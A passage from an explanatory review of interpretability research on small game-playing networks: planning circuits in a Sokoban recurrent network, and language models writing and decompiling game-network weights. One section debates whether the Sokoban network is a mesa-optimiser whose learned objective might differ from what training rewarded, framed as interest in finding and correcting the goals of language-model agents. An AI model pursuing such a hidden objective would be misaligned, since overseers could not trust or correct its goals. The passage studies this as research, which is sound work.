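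Splitting the bumps into waves shows why. In a bump of width σ, the strength of a wave of frequency k is proportional to exp(−σ²k²/2). This is greatest at k = 0, which is uniform activity with no pattern. Subtracting a wider bump removes mainly the low frequencies. With the right balance between the two bumps, the strongest remaining wave has a definite length, and the activity of the network's units tends to repeat at that spacing. Doubling the width of both bumps doubles this length. As this predicts, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the grid spacing followed the width they chose for the outputs. When they gave the outputs varied widths and several peaks each, which is closer to the brain's position-coding cells, the networks tracked position just as well but the grids disappeared.

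Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) argued in a follow-up, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. The 2026 review is more favourable to the theory. It describes several later networks that learned path integration and developed a group of grid cells. According to the review, an *efficient* code for position that supports path integration is enough to produce them. The two positions partly agree, because efficiency is a further demand on top of tracking position, and Schaeffer and colleagues also expect grids to appear more reliably under further demands, such as activity that is never negative and a code that can correct its own errors.

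Wijmans and colleagues left open whether their blind agents have grid-like units. Those agents receive their position at every step, so they have less need to develop such units. The absence of grid-like units would be weak evidence that an agent fails to track its position, since most of the 11,000 networks tracked theirs to within 10 centimetres without them.

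## A Sokoban network whose planning was read from its weights

Researchers have decoded the memory of one small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and have also used its weights to trace much of how that memory changes and leads to a movement. The network moves a figure around a grid instead of a robot around a building, but it too has a recurrent memory and has to find routes past obstacles.

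### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box moves it one square if the square beyond is free. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels measure 10 by 10 squares, including a border of walls, and contain four boxes and four targets.

The network is a DRC(3,3), or Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM built from convolutions, so its hidden state is a stack of grids instead of a list of numbers. The first 3 is the number of layers, and the second is the number of times they all run before each move. Each run is called a *tick*, and the third layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick, so that nine layers of computation precede every move. Each layer has 32 channels, for 96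 in all, and every channel has one position for each square of the board. After the last tick, a small conventional network turns the third layer's grids into probabilities for the four moves.

Training is *model-free*, meaning that the network receives rewards, mainly for placing boxes and finishing levels, but no program that predicts what a move will do. Trained copies still behave as if they plan, because they solve more levels when researchers show them the first image several times before letting them move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six of these *thinking steps* raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points. Without them, the agent often walks in circles before it touches a box. According to *Pacing outside the box*, a post on the same network by the AI safety organisation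 FAR.AI, thinking steps removed 75 per cent of the circles that began in the first five moves, so the circling probably serves to gain computing time.

A reader of that post asked how anyone could tell that the network used the extra time to search. Behaviour alone cannot show whether it was searching or only extracting more complex features from the current board, as a deeper network without memory would.

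### Plans that probes can read and edit

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC(3,3) they had trained. They guessed that the network stored, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". Both depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could label a square only after watching the rest of the game.

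Each linear probe predicted a square's future from just the 32 activations at that square in one layer. These probes did far better than similar ones given the board itself, and adding the activations of the eight surrounding squares barely helped. The network therefore stores information about a square's future mostly at that square's own position in the grid.

The decoded directions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly connected boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the arrows grew forward from boxes, backward from targets, and in several parts of the board at once. In some levels, a longer route replaced a short one that turned out to be blocked. The researchers selected these examples, but across 1,000 episodes the decoded plans also became more accurate on average while the agent stood still for five steps.

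To test whether the agent uses the plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe has one weight vector for each of the five values, and adding a vector to the activations at a square should write that value there:

new activations at the square = old activations + probe vector for the chosen value

They built levels with a short and a long route, then wrote "never" along the short one and a direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

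| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | With random vectors | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits often worked too, so some of these simple, handmade levels were easy to disturb, but the gap is large in every layer. On ordinary hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that a more precise edit changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they counted a success if the edit worked for any of the three other directions. The difference arises partly because edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end tended to have no effect.

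Probes and edits locate the plan and show that it affects the network's behavior, but they don't identify which weights build it. A set of rules would have to describe that.

### Channels that hold a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the weights of the FAR.AI network in *Interpreting learned search* (2025) and published a revised account as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026). They began by inspecting all 96 channels by eye and could interpret many of them without a probe. In one channel, for example, a strong activation at a square means that the agent will push a box down from there. The researchers call channels that hold future moves *path channels*.

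| Group | Number of channels | What a strong activation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which the agent will push a box from this square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will walk from this square |
| Combined paths | 29 | Moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The coming move, at the agent's square or across the whole grid |
| Objects | 8 | Targets, and in some channels boxes or the agent |
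| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. A route is a chain of squares, each holding the direction that leads to the next. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the square needs two entries, which the network stores in separate channels. Short-term channels hold moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels hold those from about ten to 50 steps ahead. For example, one box may have to move right from a square and another may later have to move down from it. Until the first box has moved, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel at that square. The suppression then ends, and the long-term "down" entry passes into the short-term channel.

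Written as rules, the procedure that Taufeeque and colleagues recovered looks roughly like this:

1. Start a piece of path at every box and every target.
2. Extend paths forward from boxes and backward from targets, straight ahead where possible and with a turn otherwise.
3. Stop at targets, boxes and walls. If a path runs into a wall, withdraw it from that end.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, strengthen the stronger and suppress the weaker.
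5. Walk to the place from which the agent can make the next push, and push.

Each line summarises many weights, and the evidence is better for some lines than for others.

### Several linear layers read as one

The first rule depends on the encoder, which turns the image into input for the recurrent layers. The encoder's two convolutional layers have no nonlinear step between or after them. Training can therefore mix the units between the layers freely, as described earlier, so their individual weights mean little. Multiplying the two layers together removes the mixing.

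The rotated network from the first section shows why. Its two units were 0.866 × left − 0.5 × right and 0.5 × left + 0.866 × right, with output weights of 1.366 and −0.366. Multiplying each unit's input weights by its output weight and adding the results recovers the readable weights that the rotation had hidden, which are 1.366 × 0.866 − 0.366 × 0.5 = 1 for the left wall and 1.366 × (−0.5) − 0.366 × 0.866 = −1 for the right wall.

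Convolutions combine in the same way, but the combined kernel covers more squares. Suppose the first layer computes each square minus its right neighbour, and the second adds each result to the result on its right. For neighbouring squares a, b and c, this gives (a − b) + (b − c) = a − c. The combined kernel has weights 1, 0 and −1, so it compares squares two apart, which neither layer does alone.

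Taufeeque and colleagues combined the encoder's two 4-by-4 kernels and the 3-by-3 kernel that follows them into a single 9-by-9 kernel that applies directly to the image's colours. Each square in the image is one pixel, and each kind of object has its own colour. The combined kernels for pushing a box right respond at squares with a box slightly to the left or a target slightly to the right. This is almost a human-readable rule for where a rightward path should begin.

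The method stops at the first nonlinear step, which comes straight afterwards. Each recurrent layer computes four grids of *gate* values, i, j, f and o, and combines them position by position:

c = f × (previous c) + i × j

h = o × tanh(c)

Here h is the part of the hidden state that contains the path channels, c is a second store of memory, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To simplify this, the researchers replaced each part with its average and measured how far the solve rate fell. Averaging f lowered it by 2.7 per cent, and averaging the stored c at the start of each step lowered it by 21.3 per cent. Averaging i, j, o or h left the network unable to solve any level. The researchers therefore concentrated on those four, which is a reasonable way to make progress but leaves out c, even though it substantially affects the solve rate.

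### Growing and withdrawing a path

*Plan-extension kernels*, which are 3-by-3 kernels between path channels, lengthen paths. In a channel for pushing right, a positive weight on the left neighbour copies a path one square to the right, and a positive weight on the right neighbour copies it one square to the left. The first extends paths forward from boxes, and the second extends them backward from targets. Other kernels produce turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so paths tend to run straight until something stops them.

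A row of four squares shows how such weights can also remove a path. The weights below are invented and much simpler than the real ones. Square 1 holds a box, squares 2 and 3 are floor, and square 4 is a wall. Every square has one value for "push right", which starts at 0, and all the squares update together:

- A box or floor square adds its left neighbour's value to twice its right neighbour's value. The box square then adds 1. Totals above 1 become 1, and totals below −1 become −1.
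- A wall square takes the value −1 if its left neighbour was positive, and 0 otherwise.

| Update | Square 1 (box) | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 (wall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The path grows by one square per update and reaches the wall at update 4. On square 3, the next total is 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, and the negative value then moves back to the box. Nothing changes after update 7. The weight that carries the −1 back is the same one that would grow a path leftwards from a target, so withdrawing the path requires no separate mechanism. It does depend on the balance between the two neighbours' weights. If both were 1, the path would shrink by one square, grow back and hit the wall again every four updates.

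In the real network, the negative value comes from the formula for h. The wall makes o negative, so when a path pushes activation onto the wall square, the product is negative. Taufeeque and colleagues traced this effect in a 20-by-20 level. A path grew back from the target up a corridor, turned and hit a wall. Negative values then spread back along the path and weakened the direction it had taken at the last junction. The other branch grew until it met the path from the box. When the researchers forced the values near the wall to be positive, the network drew a path straight through the wall.

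They repeated this test across 512 levels. They picked moments when a path's value fell by more than half in one step next to a square with a negative value, and forced that negative value to be positive. This prevented the fall in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent for short-term ones, so the third rule accounts for only about half of the withdrawals in short-term channels. The researchers suggest that negative values in these channels have other uses, such as competition between directions. That is plausible, but they did not check it by filtering out those cases.

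The kernels are also less regular than the description. The growth pattern is clear in an average of many extension kernels, but when the researchers displayed the individual kernels for pushing boxes down, many had the ideal pattern and most did not. The rule describes what the kernels do together, so a person reading them one at a time could easily miss it.

### Competition between directions

A box often has more than one route to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which "down, then right" and "right, then down" were equally good. Both routes appeared in the path channels at first, with similar strengths at the box's square, but within two steps "down" had suppressed "right".

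The kernels between short-term channels explain this. On average, each direction has a positive weight to itself and negative weights to the others, so a small lead grows. The weight from "down" to itself is slightly larger than the one for "right", which breaks the tie. When the researchers set the kernels between these two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

Competition also explains how an alternative can return after a failure. In the invented example, suppose square 1 also has a value for "push down", equal to 0.5 minus the value for "push right". While "push right" is at 1, "push down" is at −0.5 and the downward path stays off. After "push right" falls to −1, "push down" rises to 1.5, which counts as 1, and the downward path can begin.

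The weights suggest that the network roughly follows the rule "take whichever route connects first, and the stronger one if they tie". On ordinary boards, short routes connect first, so the network usually takes the shortest route. Its moves there also fit the rule "prefer short paths", and a decision tree trained on them could not tell the two rules apart. The researchers tested the network on another level, where one route was 13 squares long and the other seven, by starting it with both routes partly drawn. When each route lacked its last two squares, the network chose the longer one, which reached the target with a higher activation because it ran straight. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. The evidence is a single level with an artificial starting state, but it agrees with predictions based on the kernels.

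To turn the chosen path into a move, one kernel first copies "push the box down" into an agent channel one square higher, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down. Extension kernels in the agent channels then connect that square to the agent. The next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's square and spread it across the grid, where the final layers read it.

### Tests of the labels

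If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should do more damage than erasing that of the other channels. At one step, the researchers replaced the activations of one group of channels with those the network would have computed from the previous image with an empty memory. This removes what the channels carried over from earlier steps but keeps their immediate reaction to the board.

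| Channels with erased memory | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they involve equal numbers of channels, and the path channels mattered about four times as much. The 10.5 per cent is still evidence that the account is incomplete, because the unlabelled and object channels hold some information from the past that helps solve levels and that the five rules do not include.

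In a more specific test, the researchers wrote a different move into the channels and checked whether the agent made it. As with the 82.5 per cent figure for probes, any alternative direction counted.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels spread across the grid | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
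| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The next-action channels lie just before the output, so their high scores are unsurprising. For box movement, the channels' lead over the probe is within the margins of error, which are about two percentage points either way for each. For agent movement, the lead is large, but the channels still score only 53.2 per cent. The researchers attribute this to moments when the agent is pushing a box and the box channels decide the move.

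The channels would be more useful than the probes for writing rules even if both scored equally well. The network computes each channel, so a researcher can follow the kernels that lead into and out of it. A probe's vector mixes many channels in proportions chosen to predict a label, and the network need not compute that mixture.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found support for the labels without any editing. They tried to predict each channel's activation from five facts about the current board and 12 facts about future moves. For box-movement channels, the average correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.66, compared with 0.21 when they used only the current board, so those channels clearly depend on future moves. The correlation was lower for the combined channels, at 0.48, and for the unlabelled channels, at 0.40. The combined channels are the largest group, making up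 nearly half of the 59. The researchers regard these numbers as lower bounds, because a linear prediction cannot capture plans that are still forming or that the network has rejected. Even so, the small gap between the combined and unlabelled channels suggests that labelled and unlabelled channels are not sharply distinct.

### Stronger weights for larger boards

If this account of the mechanism is right, the network should fail on large boards that need long paths, because activation fades as a path grows and training on 10-by-10 boards never required paths to reach that far. The network solved a level with long zigzag corridors on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares but not on larger ones. It solved the level with the false corridor at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. Displays of the path channels showed the expected cause, with paths fading out after 10 to 15 squares.

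Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state, including the extension kernels, by 1.2. With no further training, the network solved the zigzag level at sizes up to 25 by 25 and the false-corridor level at 40 by 40, which has 16 times the area of its training boards. When they multiplied the kernels by 1.4 instead, the network failed the 40-by-40 level. Paths got stuck in a loop that the network could not undo, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

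Few results in this field show so directly that understanding weights can be useful, because the repair followed from the diagnosis. But the result only partly fits the theory. If fading in the path channels were the whole problem, strengthening only their kernels should have been enough, but this worked less well than strengthening all the kernels that update the hidden state. The original output layers accept only 10-by-10 boards, so for larger ones the researchers replaced them with a 135-parameter probe that picks the next move from the last layer. The probe's choice matched the original output 77.9 per cent of the time.

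### Other training runs

To check whether these structures were an accident of one network's training, the researchers looked for them in four more DRC(3,3) networks with different random starting weights. An automatic method labelled 28 to 36 channels in each as holding future moves or the next action, compared with 38 in the original. All four had short-term channels, long-term channels and extension kernels, and most of the networks had the pattern of competition between directions. The automatic labels are rough. When compared with the hand-made labels for box and agent channels in the original network, they had an F1 score of 0.74, where 1 would mean no missed or false labels.

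In saved copies of the original network, the weight pattern behind this competition, positive within a direction and negative between directions, was already complete after 19 million of the two billion training steps. Later steps made the weights larger but kept the pattern.

So the design and the task seem to favour this solution, at least for this kind of network. The channel numbers differ from run to run, so a researcher has to find them again each time.

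### Why this network was readable

This network was easier to interpret than a robot's would be because the board is already a grid and a convolutional layer keeps a position for every square. The researchers could therefore compare a channel with the board square by square, though they had to correct for many channels being shifted by a square or two. The 512-unit memory of an indoor agent has no such layout.

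Moves in Sokoban are exact and go in only four directions, so a plan fits into a handful of channels, and it either includes pushing a box down from a given square or does not. An indoor agent's small turns and steps have no natural equivalent on a floor plan. Sokoban also requires almost no vision, because each square is one pixel whose colour identifies the object. The network therefore avoids the problem that decision trees had with camera images. The whole board is visible at every step, so the network's memory has to hold a plan but not a record of rooms that are out of view.

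The network is also easier to read because it is small. It has about 1.29 million weights, roughly a hundredth of the number in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and people can look through its 96 channels one by one. The network still spreads each direction over several channels, much as the maze solver did with the cheese, but here the copies have identifiable uses. Some cover different time spans. Each convolution can extend a path by only one square, so copies in successive layers let it grow by several squares in one step.

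Part of this work may soon be automated. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of six AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans. The agents had no web access and were not given the findings of Bush and colleagues, whose study Chung had also worked on. Over three runs, they recovered an average of 8.33 of the study's 11 main findings. They did best at finding what probes can decode and less well at interventions and at explaining how plans form. They missed that the network plans from both ends.

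### What "partially" leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues say they have *partially* reverse-engineered the network, and the parts they have not explained affect its decisions. The 21 unlabelled channels are the most obvious gap. The researchers describe these channels as not very useful in an appendix, but they write in the main text that the channels' activations are sometimes important and seem to matter more on difficult levels.

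The account also does not explain how the network chooses which box to move. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to a second and then returns to the first, which saves walking. An engineer could use the five rules to predict a box's route, but not when the agent will leave that box for another. The rules also do not explain why paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets within about 10 to 15 squares, instead of in every direction.

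Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can switch the network to a different plan for no reason the researchers could find. Any faithful translation into rules would have to reproduce these switches. They might come from small differences in activation that competition magnifies, in which case the rules would need numbers as well as words.

Nobody has yet turned the description into a separate program that plays Sokoban, so its fidelity cannot be compared with that of decision trees. The tests support individual parts of the description, such as a channel, a kernel or a way of withdrawing a path, but they do not show how often all the parts together would choose the network's move. The analysis also covers only one game and one network design. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a ResNet, a convolutional network without recurrent memory,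 but that network may use a different procedure.

### Is the network an optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues also make a larger claim, that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. A mesa-optimiser is an optimiser produced by training, and its objective might differ from the one that the training rewarded.

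There is good evidence that the network searches internally. It builds several partial routes, lets them compete and abandons those that fail. Extra time does more than deepen the features, since extra ticks visibly lengthen and prune paths. This differs from the 2024 view of Taufeeque and colleagues, who concluded, with low confidence, that the network does *not* generate several plans and select the one with the highest predicted value. They had found no representation of a plan's value, and no link between the benefit of thinking time and the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm.

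The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues now treat the strength of a path as its value, because it decides which path survives. But the same numbers also encode the path itself, and they reflect how the kernels built it. The test with the 13-square route shows that strength does not measure length, although the training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step. The researchers consider this mismatch harmless, but it could equally mean that strength is not an estimate of reward. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call it "sort of a value function" in the slides for their 2026 conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, which fits the evidence better than the unqualified term.

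*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post from an earlier FAR.AI project, describes a network that marks the route through a maze by spreading negative values from the dead ends until only the connecting path remains. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" but notes that it can pursue only a very limited range of goals. The Sokoban network also chooses between routes and revises them. In both networks, the goal lies largely in how the kernels start, spread and stop a path.

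The Sokoban network therefore plans by Bush and colleagues' definition, because it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them. It meets the stricter definition only if path strength counts as an explicit objective. This matters because Taufeeque and colleagues hope that similar work could find and correct the goals of language-model agents. An engineer could edit a separate objective without changing the planning, but changing how this network values a path would mean changing the kernels that also build the path.

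## Networks written by language models compared with trained ones

The Sokoban researchers tried to work out rules from trained weights but left part of the network unexplained. In November 2026, researchers reported that language models can write the weights of small game-playing networks. These networks are a useful comparison because a readable plan probably preceded the weights. However, they play games on small grids with exact inputs, and none of them uses a camera to steer.

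### A Breakout network written in one reply

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, for networks that play three simplified arcade games. Astra received each game's rules and source code and had to supply every weight in a single reply. It could not run code, train the network or see it play. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball to break bricks, Astra's network scored 517 points on average, while a network of the same design that the researchers trained with PPO for 500 million steps scored 25. In the other two games, the trained networks scored higher.

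The margin in Breakout is little evidence about training in general. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, consider the PPO baseline probably weak and cite a tuned PPO agent that scored 679, though possibly under different conditions. When they repeated the writing experiment at the Alan Turing Institute, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To test whether Astra was recalling a network from its training data, they also asked it for networks for two new versions of the game, one mirrored and one upside down. Those networks averaged 515, while the network written for ordinary Breakout scored almost nothing on either version.

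Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, pointed out that the original report lacked an obvious baseline, the same strategy written as ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues supplied one by asking several models for a Python program with otherwise the same prompt:

| Model (release in 2026) | Breakout: program | Breakout: network | Asterix: program | Asterix: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 580 | 31 | 25 | 18 |
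| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 79 | 31 | 301 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | 626 | 112 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 696 | 457 | 127 | 66 |

Each program score comes from a single program, and the 112 includes two runs in which Opus 5.5 ran out of space before writing any weights. Even so, the programs always did better, and the July models could write a strong program for at least one game but no strong network.

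In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) found a similar order in 20 unpublished puzzle games. When a model had one attempt, its network solved at least half of the test episodes only in games where its Python program did too. This is consistent with the models devising a program first and then expressing it in weights, but Lehmann notes that any output format harder than Python could produce the same pattern.

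### Six units and a landing column

The Breakout network's input is 600 numbers, each 0 or 1, from a 10-by-10 grid with six channels for different kinds of object. Two hidden layers of 32 units lead to scores for six actions. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are not zero, and only six of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. Two of these track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The weights from the brick inputs are all zero, so the bricks don't affect how the network plays.

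A simplified unit shows how one layer can predict where the ball will land. The ball is in one square at a time, so the unit can have a separate weight for each square. Each of these weights is the column where a ball moving right from that square will land, after any bounce. The weight for each paddle position is minus the paddle's column. If the ball will land in column 7 and the paddle is in column 5, the unit's total is 7 − 5 = 2, so the paddle has to move right. Anyone who knows which weight belongs to which square can read the weights as a table of answers.

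The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, which makes its units act as switches. Suppose a unit subtracts the paddle's column from the column where the ball will land, multiplies the difference by a weight, and applies tanh, which keeps the output between −1 and 1. With a weight of 200, the unit follows a conditional rule, with an output of 1 if the ball will land at least one column to the right of the paddle, −1 if it will land to the left, and 0 if the paddle is already in place. With a weight of 0.08, the output is 0.08 at a distance of one column and 0.38 at five. The unit never clearly switches on, and its effect depends on how the next layer combines many such intermediate values.

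### From weights back to Python

Goworek and colleagues gave the Breakout network to two agents, one running Astra and one running Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to translate it into Python. The agents had the weights, the game's rules and its source code. They could use Python to analyse the weights, but were instructed not to run any layer of the network or simulate the game. Nothing enforced these instructions, although another agent later checked that neither had broken them. Astra finished in about four minutes and Opus 5.5 in about six.

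Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and had the same average score, 502.9, over 1,000 games. Unlike a tree distilled from recorded behaviour, these programs were derived from the weights, and they match the design Astra described when it wrote the network.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did as well as Astra, although Astra might have had an advantage with its own work and GPT-5.6 Sol could not write a strong Breakout network itself. When the researchers withheld all information about the game, Astra and Opus 5.5 still produced exact programs and worked out that the inputs formed a 10-by-10 grid.

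The method also worked on networks that play badly. Astra and Opus 5.5 decompiled three more written networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1, and the resulting programs matched the networks in every state tested, including their mistakes. This suggests the translations are faithful, since a translator that merely wrote a sensible Breakout program would have left the mistakes out.

The network that scored 336, written by Opus 5.5, also shows why large weights help. Its switches use weights of 3 and −3, and tanh(3) is 0.995, just short of fully on. An exact translation of this network into rules holds only for boards that can occur in play, while the translation of Astra's network also holds for impossible boards.

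### The missing comparison

Goworek and colleagues found that nearly all the weights in a network trained with PPO were non-zero, with a median size of 0.08 and none as large as 9. In the networks written by Astra and Opus 5.5, only 4 and 6 per cent of the weights were non-zero, and those had median sizes of 10 and 30, respectively. A reader of the trained network could not ignore most of its weights as zeros, and few of its units are likely to switch cleanly between on and off.

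These are reasons to expect trained weights to be harder to translate, but nobody seems to have published an attempt to decompile a trained game network in the same way. Goworek and colleagues decompiled only networks that language models had written. Their perfect scores show that written networks are readable, but measuring how much less readable trained networks are would require running the same test on a trained network.

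The test looks feasible. Takehi and colleagues did not release the PPO networks they used as the baseline, but according to Maier they did release the trained networks that Astra read in a separate experiment. One of these plays Breakout and has 17,253 weights. The test would need to limit the program's length so that it couldn't simply copy the network's arithmetic.

There is some indirect evidence that language models have difficulty following trained or arbitrary weights through several layers. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a model with three billion parameters to predict a tiny transformer's output from its weights. The model had access to every weight but could not learn to chain many multiplications and nonlinear steps in one pass. Agents that can use Python do not have this problem with arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence of what Astra could do with a trained network. For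 such an agent, the harder part would be finding a short description of what the arithmetic achieves.

### Written and trained weights in one design

Lehmann's study comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the written and trained networks had the same architecture. This was a recurrent convolutional network with 57,289 weights, whose input was a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares showing the game. After feedback on their first attempts, the four strongest language models wrote networks that solved between 33 and 56 per cent of episodes on new levels. Networks trained on the same levels that the models were given solved at most 11 per cent. Lehmann attributes this gap mainly to a difference in information, since the models were given the games' source code and the trained networks had only 15 to 30 starting positions per game.

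In the written networks, 97 per cent of the weights were exactly zero, and 86 per cent of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Most of the first-layer channels that read colour treated many colours alike, for instance by using the same pattern of weights for eight or more of them. In the trained networks, every first-layer channel had a different pattern for each of the 16 colours.

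To see how well the design could perform, Lehmann trained it on every level, including the test levels, and in all ten of the games' visual styles. The trained network solved 90 per cent of the test episodes, but only 26 per cent when Lehmann shuffled the colours. Astra's written networks did as well with shuffled colours as before. The trained network seems to have relied on particular colours, whereas the written ones relied on shapes and positions. A faithful translation of a written network might therefore be "move towards the exit", but accurate rules for the trained one would need to mention the exit's colour and probably much else.

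The language models' names for parts of their networks were mostly accurate. Lehmann predicted the effects of disabling named parts in five strong written networks, then disabled them, and 14 of the 17 predictions were right. One network had channels described as a *flood fill*, a procedure that spreads outward from a square to find everything connected to it. Setting those channels to zero reduced the network's success rate from 97 per cent to 0. By contrast, the trained CoinRun agent kept much of its ability to avoid buzzsaws after the researchers removed its buzzsaw feature.

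### Does it matter that rules came first?

Whether weights produced from rules can be translated back into those rules depends on how the rules produced them, as one of Lehmann's experiments shows. Lehmann trained the fixed network to copy the actions of the language models' Python programs, so its behaviour came from rules but training set its weights. The copies solved 92 per cent of the starting positions they had trained on. On new levels they solved 10 per cent, while the programs solved more than 99 per cent. Training had fitted only the programs' actions on familiar levels, so a faithful translation of a copy could not be the original program.

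Weights written from rules can also be hard to read. The Breakout network has 26 unused units in its first layer. Someone could turn these into 13 pairs of identical units with random input weights, and give the two units in each pair opposite output weights so that their effects cancel. The network would play exactly as before, but more than 80 per cent of its weights would be non-zero. A careful reader could still spot the pairs, but the rules would no longer stand out.

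Training can also produce weights that people can partly translate, as the Sokoban network shows. The written networks were easier to translate because few of their weights were non-zero, each unit had one function, and decisions worked like switches. A language model that plans a program first tends to write weights this way.

The readable form is also easy to destroy. Lehmann added random noise to the written networks, only a ten-millionth the typical size of the weights in each part, and average success fell from 51 to 31 per cent, mostly because weights that had been exactly zero no longer were. Further training with PPO reduced average success to 4 per cent at the first checkpoint. When Lehmann asked for weights that could withstand noise, two of three models produced networks that tolerated about 10,000 times as much, but PPO still ruined them.

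Training from scratch did no better. Some networks that Astra designed solved 89 per cent of the test episodes with Astra's weights, but only 1 per cent with random starting weights and ordinary training. These experiments used a limited training budget, and the PPO results rest mainly on three or four games. The results still count against the plan of having a language model write a readable navigation policy and then improving it through training while its rules stay visible.

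### What the input layer gives away

Language models can extract some information from trained weights. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the weights of four trained game networks, and it named all four games without tools. When Goworek and colleagues replicated the test, both Astra and Opus 5.5 named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts, but did no better than guessing when the researchers shuffled the weights.

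Much of this information is visible without a language model. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to measure the overall size of the 32 weights leaving each input, and plotted the results as a heatmap of the board. The inputs came with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". In the Breakout heatmap, the agent's channel shows a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. The Pac-Man heatmap shows the corridors of the maze.

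Training leaves this picture behind for a simple reason. The adjustment to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input multiplied by an error signal:

change in weight ∝ input × error signal

If a certain kind of object never appears in a square during training, the corresponding input is always 0 and its weights keep their small starting values. The heatmap therefore mostly shows where objects appeared during training. It is of little use for working out what the network does when they appear.

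To test whether Astra read more than this, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment and asked Astra about each network three times:

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole, where doing nothing hits a mole | Nine holes in a 3-by-3 pattern, some dangerous, and the game's name | How to hit a mole |
| An asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its shots | A target on the bottom row, with moving hazards on the way | That the spaceship fires the hazards |
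| A shooter that stays on the middle row | A player confined to one row | In two of three runs, that "up" and "down" fire shots |

The heatmaps show the same layouts. Astra also tended to name a familiar game even when the mechanics did not fit, and called the asteroid game Frogger all three times. It did infer some things about actions. It noticed that "up" has no effect in the asteroid game, and in one run it reasoned that a shooter that never leaves its row must use "up" and "down" for something other than moving. But rules need actions as well as conditions, and Astra recovered the places in these games much more reliably than the actions.

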